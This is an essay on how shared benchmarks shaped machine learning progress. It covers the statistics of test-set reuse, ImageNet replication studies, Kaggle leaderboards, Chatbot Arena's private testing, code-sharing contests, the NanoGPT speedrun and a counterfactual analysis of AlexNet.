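In 1987 David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online to compare his algorithms with other people's. It became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and researchers quickly began using it. After the release of MNIST in 1998, Yann LeCun kept an informal leaderboard for it on his website. Netflix and then Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, turned this kind of public ranking into contests with prize money.

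### What a common test does for a field

The dispute over Bledsoe's program shows the most basic benefit of shared tests. When two teams use different characters, nobody can tell whether one program is better or its characters were just neater. Sharing one set of cards lets the teams compare their programs fairly in an afternoon.

Shared tests let funders see progress without understanding the methods. The researcher Kenneth Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, calls Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He says researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour. This frequent self-testing may have mattered more than the official tests, since a quick score lets people drop a bad idea the same day.

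A common test also gives outsiders a way to prove themselves. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says deep learning carried a lot of stigma before the 2012 ImageNet contest. He thinks that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not have accepted it. Kyunghyun Cho, in the same collection, sees nothing special about academic benchmarks, and both are giving only their impressions.

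### How many methods one test can score

These benefits depend on the scores being accurate. A test set is a sample, so a method's score depends partly on luck and can differ from its true error rate, which is the rate it would have on an endless supply of similar examples. The more methods people test, the more likely one of them will get a very lucky score.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits this luck. With *n* test examples, the chance that one method's score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). With *k* methods, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that someone is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

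ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that the labels of ImageNet's official test images are secret, so researchers normally score their models on a separate set of 50,000 images. Suppose they test 10,000 methods and accept a 5% risk that at least one score is off by more than ε. Then 2*k*/δ is 400,000, its natural logarithm is about 12.9, and ε is √(12.9/100,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The figure would be 0.6 points for a single method and 1.3 for a million, so one large test can score a very large number of methods.

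### Tuning on the scores

The formula holds only if the researchers fix all the methods before they see any scores. In practice they look at a score, keep what helped and design the next method accordingly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that an experimenter who works this way may gradually fit the test itself, while one who designs all the models before testing any of them runs little risk of this if the test set is large.

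Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case in which 10,000 programs answer a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions at random. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck, with an average of about 50.2%. A majority vote among these 5,000 programs is right on about 60% of the test questions, but on only half of new questions. The test score is off by 10 points, about nine times the limit for methods fixed in advance, because the programs in the vote were chosen by their scores on the same test.

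This kind of selection can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), whereas the error for fixed methods grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*. Textbooks have warned against the practice since at least 1973. Researchers have nevertheless tested methods on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, so by the early 2010s they had good reason to fear that much of the reported progress was not real.

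### New test images for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. They then used the new images to test models from roughly a decade of research.

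| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, a drop equal to about five years of progress by one measure, but the models' ranking barely changed. On average, a model that scored one point higher than another on the old images scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. The figure was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that researchers had probably tuned on even more heavily. Later models' gains were therefore larger on the new images, when they should have been smaller if those models had improved by learning the quirks of the old test.

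The drop seems to come mostly from the choice of images. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. In the version where workers agreed most often that the picture showed the object, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. In the version that matched the original most closely on agreement, it was about 12 points lower. So the workers' agreement strongly affects accuracy, but the old and new images must also differ in some other way.

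The experiment couldn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same number of points. Testing for that requires examples from the same source that were set aside at the start, and Kaggle's contests have them. Kaggle divides its test examples into two parts without telling contestants which is which. It uses one part to score entries on the public leaderboard during the contest and the other to decide the final ranking.

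Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is the cleaner test, although a contest that lasts a few months gives researchers less chance to overfit to its test set than ImageNet did. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by these findings.

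### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that real models are much more alike than random guessers. A better image model usually gets the same pictures right as a worse one, plus some harder ones. When models make similar mistakes, the best score depends less on luck than it would among 10,000 independent guessers.

Another explanation is what Hardt and Recht call the leaderboard principle. Researchers mostly care whether a method beats the record by a clear margin, and rarely publish one that doesn't. An algorithm called the Ladder turns this habit into a rule by reporting a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old record. Someone who submits thousands of slightly different methods learns almost nothing from most submissions. With this rule, the possible error in the record grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number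 of attempts.

A habit of publishing is a weaker safeguard than the Ladder, because researchers still see their unpublished scores and can tune their models to them. Recht and colleagues found little reason to favour one explanation over the other, and Hardt and Recht doubt that the two together explain everything.

A short recipe also leaves little room for overfitting. Suppose that someone with no knowledge of the test scores could rebuild a model from 1,032 bits of instructions, the length of Arora and Zhang's ImageNet recipe. Only 2^1032 recipes of that length are possible, and the set of them does not depend on the test scores. Using that number as *k* in the formula limits the error to about 8.5 points, however many times people used the test. This limit is loose, but far better than the one the general theory gives for a test used tens of thousands of times.

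### Would another dataset have done?

Even if the ranking on ImageNet is real, it might not hold on other datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and 118 of them are dog breeds. Researchers who spend years improving their results on it could end up with methods that are mainly good at distinguishing dog breeds.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could manage. They chose 1,000 unrelated classes, none of them in ImageNet, and picked 1,000 pictures for each from a huge web crawl by matching captions to the class's definition. Nobody checked the labels. They then took nine well-known network designs, dating from 2012 (AlexNet) to the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch with the same tuning budget.

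The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, partly because many labels were wrong. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a different benchmark could have led researchers to the same improvements, and that ImageNet may have been special only in its scale and diversity. They also mention an earlier study in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to smaller and older datasets, which suggests that scale matters.

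The experiment tested nine designs chosen because they were influential and widely available, so all nine had already succeeded on ImageNet. It left out ideas that researchers had dropped because of poor results on ImageNet, some of which might have done well on ImageNot. The experiment shows that ImageNet's winners were good at more than ImageNet, but it's harder to say whether a field working on ImageNot would have found the same winners.

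### Leaderboards and effort

An accurate ranking doesn't necessarily speed anyone up. It could slow people down, since a contestant who sees a rival far ahead may quit. But a contestant who can't see rivals' scores may stop too early, believing the work is good enough.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied the effect of public leaderboards on Kaggle contests. They used data from 57 contests, with an average of 894 teams and about $30,000 in prize money, to fit a model of how teams decide whether to make another submission or give up. By using the model to simulate the contests without a public leaderboard, they estimate that the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger teams.

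All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the comparison relies on the model being accurate. The model assumes that teams weigh the effort of another attempt against their chance of winning, work on one submission at a time and never hold one back. It also treats each score as a random draw that depends on the team's ability. It therefore leaves out learning, which is probably the main way that scores help researchers, since they can use a good score to decide what to try next.

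As a check that doesn't depend on these assumptions, Lemus and Marshall set up 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have a public leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard received more submissions and had higher top scores, and both differences were statistically significant.

This is a randomised experiment on the right kind of task, and most of the other supposed causes of progress have no evidence this strong. But it is quite narrow, because every contest in it, with or without a leaderboard, already had a common dataset and scoring rule. The experiment therefore measures what a public ranking adds to a shared test, not the value of the test itself. The prizes also make Kaggle unlike ordinary research, where someone who falls behind can switch to another problem.

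The leaderboard helped most in contests where strong teams' scores varied widely, as would be expected when there are many possible approaches. Extra competitors on TopCoder also helped most on unpredictable problems, so competition may be more useful when nobody knows the right approach. If so, leaderboards probably helped image recognition in 2010 more than they would help a field where researchers already know they want a larger network.

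### What a high score means

Critics of benchmarks often object that people use scores on one narrow task to support much broader claims. In 2015 researchers announced that a model had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet. The human error rate it beat was 5.1%, counting an answer as wrong only if the correct label was not among the top five guesses. That rate came from one person, who had practised on 500 images. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong.

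Hardt and Recht describe a later, more careful comparison, which found that models only caught up with the best human labeller in 2020. On the 590 classes that are objects, the best person, with an error rate below 1%, still made fewer mistakes than the best model. Much of the models' supposed superhuman ability was knowledge of dog breeds. Similar care is sensible with any test meant to measure general ability, because its makers had to pick particular questions, and a model can be good at those without being good at everything else.

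Salaudeen and Hardt reply by separating two uses of a benchmark. One is to judge whether a program is safe to use in a hospital, for example, which depends on how often it will be wrong there. A benchmark score is a poor guide to that. The other is to choose between two methods to build on, and for that researchers need only know which is better. The replication studies support the second use and undermine the first. This is a good defence of benchmarks as a research tool, but they concede most of what critics say about claims to the public.

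The defence is weaker when two methods have close scores. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a position paper, cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winner often depends on which test is used. It adds that random choices at the start of training can change a score by more than the improvement a paper reports. ImageNot doesn't contradict this, because its nine designs span a decade and differ a great deal. In Recht and colleagues' replication, NASNet rose from fourth place to first, having been only 0.4 points behind the leader. A ranking that reliably separates AlexNet from its successors may therefore be useless for choosing between this year's top two entries.

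### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

A different complaint, nearly as old as shared tests themselves, is that they push everyone towards the same approach. At a conference in 1995, the researcher Lorenza Saitta said that the UCI repository let people publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a recent argument by Koch and Peterson. They observe that several approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly blame benchmarks, which reward accuracy above everything else. Researchers can reliably raise a deep network's accuracy by making it larger, so if good journals and conferences want record scores, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". An unfamiliar idea usually does worse at first and may never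 get the years of work it needs.

The other approaches may simply have faded because they were worse, and it is hard to tell that apart from this explanation. The history of MNIST also counts against the idea that a benchmark locks in whichever method is ahead. On LeCun's leaderboard in early 1999, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. Support vector machines took the lead in the early 2000s, and neural networks later regained it. If Wilson is right about the stigma, deep learning was itself the neglected approach, and a benchmark revived it.

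Koch and Peterson could answer that such reversals were possible when a record-breaking entry needed only one computer, and that a rival approach today would need an enormous budget to compete at all. That seems plausible, but ImageNot can't settle the question because all nine of its designs are neural networks.

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as the only check on a community whose members otherwise experiment as they please. On this view, much of the benefit comes from how people use a test, and the particular pictures or questions in it matter less. People compare methods by rank, publish only clear improvements and build on the best-ranked method. That would explain why a dataset as flawed as ImageNet worked so well, and it also implies that a test can stop working if people's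 habits change.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, an important leaderboard that began in 2023, lets anyone type a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these votes and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 in early 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers, including Sara Hooker, work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena and so has a stake in the dispute.

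To see how much private testing helps, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so one would expect a gap of this size from chance. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average through luck alone. Singh and colleagues' simulations give larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Gains that large would require versions that differ in quality. Part of the gain would then be real, because the company would be picking a version that users like more.

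Companies can also train on the questions that Arena users type, and makers of closed commercial models received 61% of that data. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model with the same budget and varied the share of Arena data from none to 70%. The win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Recht and colleagues looked for this pattern on ImageNet and did not find it.

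Kaggle avoids the problem by scoring final entries on examples that nobody has tuned on. The Arena could do something similar by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones. Singh and colleagues ask the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggest limiting each company to about three private versions at a time.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), by sceptics of AI, concludes from these findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That goes further than the evidence, because private testing and unequal data make the ranking unfair but don't show what voters were rewarding. A vote after one short exchange is, however, weak evidence of how a model handles a long and difficult job.

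### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

The ImageNet-era safeguards assumed that models never trained on the test examples. The web text that language models learn from often includes published test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test, will score 64%. It will rank above a model that can answer 62% and has memorised nothing. Contamination can therefore change rankings as well as scores, most easily when one developer filters test questions out of its training data and another doesn't.

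Keeping the questions secret or writing new ones prevents this. But if the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test, and scores on new questions can't be compared with last year's unless someone runs the old models again.

Tests also become less useful, or saturate, when the best methods get nearly everything right. Many networks now have an error rate below 0.5% on MNIST, and the best fail only on a few barely legible digits. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error at that level is roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers can no longer use the test to tell good methods apart. MNIST was useful for well over a decade, but tests for language models now tend to saturate much sooner. Replacing tests often gives people less time to overfit each one, but it also means that researchers rarely get the long run of comparable scores that made ImageNet so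 informative.

### How strong the case for shared tests is

There is good evidence that shared tests ranked methods correctly during the 2010s, at least when the methods' results were not too close. Misleading tests could have led researchers to spend years improving the wrong thing, but this evidently did not happen in image recognition.

The claim that shared tests made progress faster is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it. Many people credit Wayne's programme with later advances in speech recognition, but this is testimony, and speech researchers were also getting faster computers and more recordings at the time. The only experiment, by Lemus and Marshall, measured the effect of showing a ranking in short contests.

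DARPA's speech tests and the UCI repository date from the late 1980s, more than twenty years before progress sped up, so shared tests were clearly not enough by themselves. They may have needed larger datasets and faster processors to have much effect, or they may have contributed steadily without causing the acceleration.

A better study would compare areas of machine learning that adopted common tests at different times. An area has no common scores from before it had a common test, but researchers could rebuild the older methods and run them all on one modern test, much as Recht and colleagues did with a decade of image models. If the methods improved faster after each area adopted its test, and not at the same time in every area, that would be much stronger evidence for the effect of shared tests than anyone has now.

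## Contests that shared or withheld competitors' code

Some contests with a public ranking also publish everyone's code as it comes in, so contestants can see how a rival got ahead. Others keep the code secret. Because the task and scoring stay the same throughout a contest, these contests come closest to a direct test of whether open exchange speeds up progress. In the one experiment that varied whether programmers could read each other's code, those who could got the best result with less than a third as many submissions, but they also tried fewer approaches.

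### An experiment with 733 programmers

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a two-week experiment on TopCoder. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments a DNA sequence came from. Each submission had to process 100,000 sequences and was scored on both accuracy and speed. Contestants could always improve their programs by making them faster or more accurate.

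The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries and didn't know in advance what the problem would be. The researchers ranked them by skill rating and, going down the list three at a time, randomly assigned one person to each of three groups. In the closed group, contestants saw one another's scores but no code until the contest ended. In the open group, contestants could see the code of every submission immediately. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second.

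| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Open entrants made about three submissions each and reported working 10 hours, compared with seven submissions and 14 hours in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani had predicted this, because people have less reason to work hard on something a rival can copy immediately. They describe the difference in entry as significant, but based on the raw counts, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

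The best closed entry earned $500 each week and the best open entry $250, because half the open group's money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. That split may explain some of the drop in effort. Contestants also need fewer attempts of their own when they can see how other people's attempts turned out. Of the 33 open entrants, 30 looked at other people's submissions, about 34 each on average.

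To count approaches, three experts read all the code and noted which of ten basic techniques each submission used, with each distinct combination counting as one approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also made far fewer submissions and tried more approaches per submission. The distribution of submissions is better evidence that the open group converged. Two submissions picked at random from the open group had about a 15% chance of using the same approach, compared with 10% in the closed group.

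Boudreau and Lakhani add that every open submission used an approach from the better half of those tried. This finding is partly circular, because they ranked each approach by the best score anyone got with it, and the open group got the highest scores.

The large gains from sharing code were near the top of the rankings. The median entrant did slightly worse when code was shared than when it was withheld.

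Boudreau and Lakhani caution that they ran only one group under each rule, because they wanted groups large enough to show how a whole population of contestants behaves. They also caution that open entrants built on each other's code, so one unusually good early submission could have lifted all the best scores in the group. The open group's success is therefore closer to one observation than to 33. The mixed group's best score fell between the other two, as expected if the sharing rule caused the difference, but three groups would finish in that order by chance one time in six.

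They also say that the better performance under immediate sharing is "not a generalizable finding". They expect sharing to increase reuse and reduce both effort and variety in other settings too, but whether the gain outweighs the losses would depend on the problem. This problem was close to ideal for reuse because many people could quickly read a good program and improve it.

### Small changes and large departures

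*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 19 week-long contests in which anyone could read and reuse a program once it had a score. The software company MathWorks ran the contests between 1998 and 2012, with about 120 participants each and nearly 48,000 entries in total. The problems, such as protein folding and peg solitaire, were too hard to solve exactly in the time available. The prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mainly for reputation.

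Contestants who could see each other's code copied a great deal. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time, and fewer than 4% consisted mostly of new lines. When contestants could see only their own work, their programs had little code in common.

The researchers call a small change to the leading program a "tweak" and a large departure from it a "leap". Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But the average leap that took the lead improved the score 11 times as much as the average tweak that did (0.0033 against 0.0003 on a common scale).

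These averages imply that leaps produced about 40% of the total improvement, although they made up only 6% of new leaders, and that an attempted leap gained the group somewhat more, on average, than an attempted tweak. If so, contestants were too cautious from the group's point of view, though not necessarily from their own, since most leaps failed. The calculation is rough because a few very large leaps dominate the average. It also leaves out the time it takes to write a new program, and counting that time could easily reverse the comparison.

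Copying let the group combine many people's work. A typical entry borrowed directly from about three recent programs, but those had borrowed from earlier ones, so a successful entry contained code from 19 contestants on average. Entries became less varied as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that a group can settle on an inferior approach because so many people have already improved it, and neglect a better one that doesn't immediately take the lead.

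On average, the best program at the end of a contest scored about 40 times better than the first. No group worked on the same problems without sharing code, so nobody knows how much of that improvement would have happened anyway. The contests do suggest that open code needn't discourage effort, since people submitted about 20 entries each for almost no reward.

### What the Netflix Prize shared

In October 2006 the film company Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings with an error 10% lower than its own system's. Contestants received more than 100 million ratings and had to predict another 2.8 million that Netflix withheld. More than 50,000 people took part, according to Feuerverger (2012).

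Donoho classes the contest as one without code sharing, while Boudreau and Lakhani say that it disclosed intermediate solutions. The rules that Netflix (2006) published at the start largely support Donoho. Netflix published each team's score on part of the hidden ratings but kept the submitted predictions private. Prize winners had to give the judges their source code and a description that would let another specialist reproduce the result, but Netflix published only the description.

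Boudreau and Lakhani are right in a narrower sense, because some methods became public before the contest ended. Each year Netflix offered a $50,000 Progress Prize on the same terms as the main prize. Slashdot reported that a team from AT&T Labs won the first by beating Netflix's system by 8.43%, and had to disclose its solution publicly. Anyone could then read a detailed account of the leading method, but they still had to write the program themselves.

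The last 1.6 percentage points took almost two more years, but later gains are usually harder, so publishing the method may still have helped. Teams also shared ideas by discussing methods on a public forum and by joining forces. By 2009, the two leading teams were both coalitions of former rivals.

The winning entry blended several hundred algorithms. Blending works best when the algorithms make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. Some of the variety that came from teams working separately was therefore useful, but only once the teams had merged.

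### The race to train a small language model

In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants have eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and must train a model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

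Contestants can't change the training or test text, and they must repeat the run enough times to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. A later rule bans some software settings that save seconds but take a long time to prepare. Almost everything else is allowed. The code for each record is public, so the next contestant can start from it.

| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
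| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 | A new library for handling long passages efficiently |
| January 2025 | 3.0 | Many smaller changes |
| October 2025 | 2.3 | Further small changes |
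| March 2026 | 1.4 | Further small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.3 (reported) | Changes found by an automated system |

The record stayed near three minutes for about half a year in 2025 before falling again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The latest figure, 77.34 seconds, comes from Wang (2026), who credits a system built by the company Recursive. That is 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program on the same hardware. But the contest fixes the hardware only for the final run, so contestants can use as much computing power as they like to look for improvements.

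METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set by March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Ideas contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they substantially adapted made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented a further 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, which gives the fairest comparison because these factors multiply, borrowed ideas account for just over half of the speed-up, adapted ideas for almost a third and inventions for about a seventh. The classification is subjective, and METR's researcher used an AI model to help with it.

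Another analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, attributes the largest share of the gains to changes in the network's design. It estimates that nearly all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic rather than from making the chips do the same arithmetic faster.

#### Did the gains carry over to larger models?

The clearest success is Muon, an optimizer, which is a rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of examples. Muon rescales each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. METR notes that the developers of two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon.

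Jordan also used the October 2024 version of the program to train a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. This model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as at the start. The two comparisons use different scores, but they suggest that much, though not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model.

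The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, where most of the progress came from adopting the small track's improvements all at once. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger for the smaller model. In January 2026, Karpathy said he could beat GPT-2's score for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019, and that many of his program's recent improvements came from the contest (quoted in Willison 2026). Cheaper chips and better training text also helped lower the cost.

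All of this evidence except Muon comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale, and METR has similar doubts. Many records depend on settings that contestants tuned for this one task.

### Reuse and exploration

Anyone who starts from the leader's code can take the lead with a small improvement, but starting from scratch means first catching up with everyone else. Sharing code therefore helps competitors improve a known approach faster, but leaves fewer of them looking for a different one.

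Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas on the speedrun in 2026. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, one of them, djdumpling (2026), calls the shared program a "tight local optimum", meaning that almost any small change to its existing parts makes it worse. A replacement for one of those parts has to beat something that skilled people have tuned for months. The students' replacement optimizers failed, apparently because they needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up and the whole run took fewer. Such optimizers might be better for long training runs, which this contest doesn't test. The students' one success was adding about 15 lines of code, which saved roughly 0.6 seconds.

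AI agents seem to have the same difficulty. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ones, and they needed new human records to keep improving. Copying code can also spread mistakes. An AI system called Station found that one of the speedrun program's settings had no effect, a bug contestants had missed for months.

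Sharing code can greatly reduce exploration. Suppose that anyone who starts from scratch has a 5% chance of finding a much better approach. If 40 people start from scratch, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. If 36 of them improve the leader's code instead, the chance falls to 19%. But if the code stays secret, the other 39 can't use the discovery, and many will waste time on approaches that someone else has already found to be poor.

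One compromise is to keep code private at first and share it later. Boudreau and Lakhani's mixed group tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group, got a better top score and had the highest median of the three groups. MathWorks adopted a similar rule in 2004 that kept contestants from seeing one another's code for the first two days. The idea is promising, but one mixed group is very little evidence, and nobody seems to have tested how long the private period should last.

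Sharing does not always narrow the search. The first 20 speedrun records included only one invention, but about a third of the later records involved new ideas, perhaps because contestants had used up the ideas that were easy to borrow. That first invention, Muon, also depended on sharing between lines of work. Jordan developed many of its details in an earlier race to train image classifiers, and took its central calculation from a draft paper that the researcher Jeremy Bernstein sent him. People racing on one problem may converge on similar approaches when they share code, but results from another problem can give them something new to try.

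## The 2012 ImageNet result with each factor removed in turn

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points, and within two years almost every competitor had switched to neural networks. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had trained the network, now called AlexNet, on public photographs with two gaming graphics cards. All five factors were present, so AlexNet is a good case for asking what would have happened without each one. The result probably depended on the data and the graphics cards, while the contest had more effect on how other researchers reacted.

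### The contest and its winners

The organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), teams then ran their programs on newly collected test images and submitted the predictions to a server. The organisers kept the test labels secret and announced the scores when the contest closed. A program could guess five labels per image, and it made an error if none was correct.

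The table gives the winning error rates for every year except 2016. The last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. Their programs summarised the edges and textures in each part of a photograph using fixed formulas, and only the final step, usually a support vector machine, learned from the labels. The other five teams in 2012 used similar methods and had error rates from 26.2% to 34.5%. The best of them did no better than the 2011 winner, so the older approach may have been nearing its limit. That is only one year's evidence, though, and the organisers changed some of the classes between contests.

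In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used networks like AlexNet.

### What went into AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its early layers slide the same small filters across the whole image, which takes far fewer weights than connecting every unit to every pixel. It has eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took 90 passes through the photographs over five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. They wrote and released their own GPU code.

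Most of the methods were already known. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation since the 1980s, and had long distorted training images to add variety. Two methods were more recent. One was the ReLU, a simpler type of unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. On a smaller benchmark, a network of ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with traditional units. The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can rely too much on particular others.

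The 16.4% error rate came from averaging the predictions of five similar networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

### Fewer training images

The most direct test would be to train AlexNet on fewer photographs, such as a tenth of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead used more. They first trained a network on the entire ImageNet collection of 15 million images and then adapted it to the contest, which reduced the error rate of a single network from 18.2% to 16.6%. That is a small gain for about 12 times as many images. But this network also had an extra layer, and most of the additional images showed things outside the contest's classes, so we can infer little from the result about how much a smaller set would have raised the error rate.

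Overfitting is better evidence that the result depended on the amount of data. Even with 1.2 million images, the network fitted its training examples too closely unless the team used dropout and distorted the images. The team says that without the distortions it would have had to use much smaller networks. Labelled image sets before ImageNet typically had tens of thousands of images. The 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest, had about 20,000 in 20 classes.

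Krizhevsky and colleagues explain the overfitting by counting the bits of information in the labels. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the contest's labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. By the same count, the labels in PASCAL VOC would supply fewer than 100,000 bits, which suggests that the smaller set is far too small for the network. The overfitting that the team observed is more convincing evidence than this count. Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, calls it an elementary mistake to judge how well a model will generalise by counting its parameters.

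Deep networks could already do well on small datasets before AlexNet. They held the record on the MNIST digits, which had only 60,000 training images. With a smaller ImageNet, neural networks would still have been useful, but they would probably have lost much of their lead on photographs, where the same object can appear at any size, in any position and against any background.

### The processors of 2002

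Published speed ratios give a rough idea of how long AlexNet would have taken to train ten years earlier. Cireşan's GPU was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor in 2010, so two such cards do the work of about 80 processors. Compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, which is a factor of 26 over the eight years back to 2002:

5.5 days × 80 × 26 ≈ 11,400 days, or about 31 years.

This estimate is probably too long, because the 1.5-fold trend already includes some of the gain from GPUs, which the calculation therefore counts twice. Using the trend alone for all ten years, a factor of 58, gives 5.5 × 58 ≈ 320 days. That is probably too short, because GPUs outpaced the trend for this kind of work.

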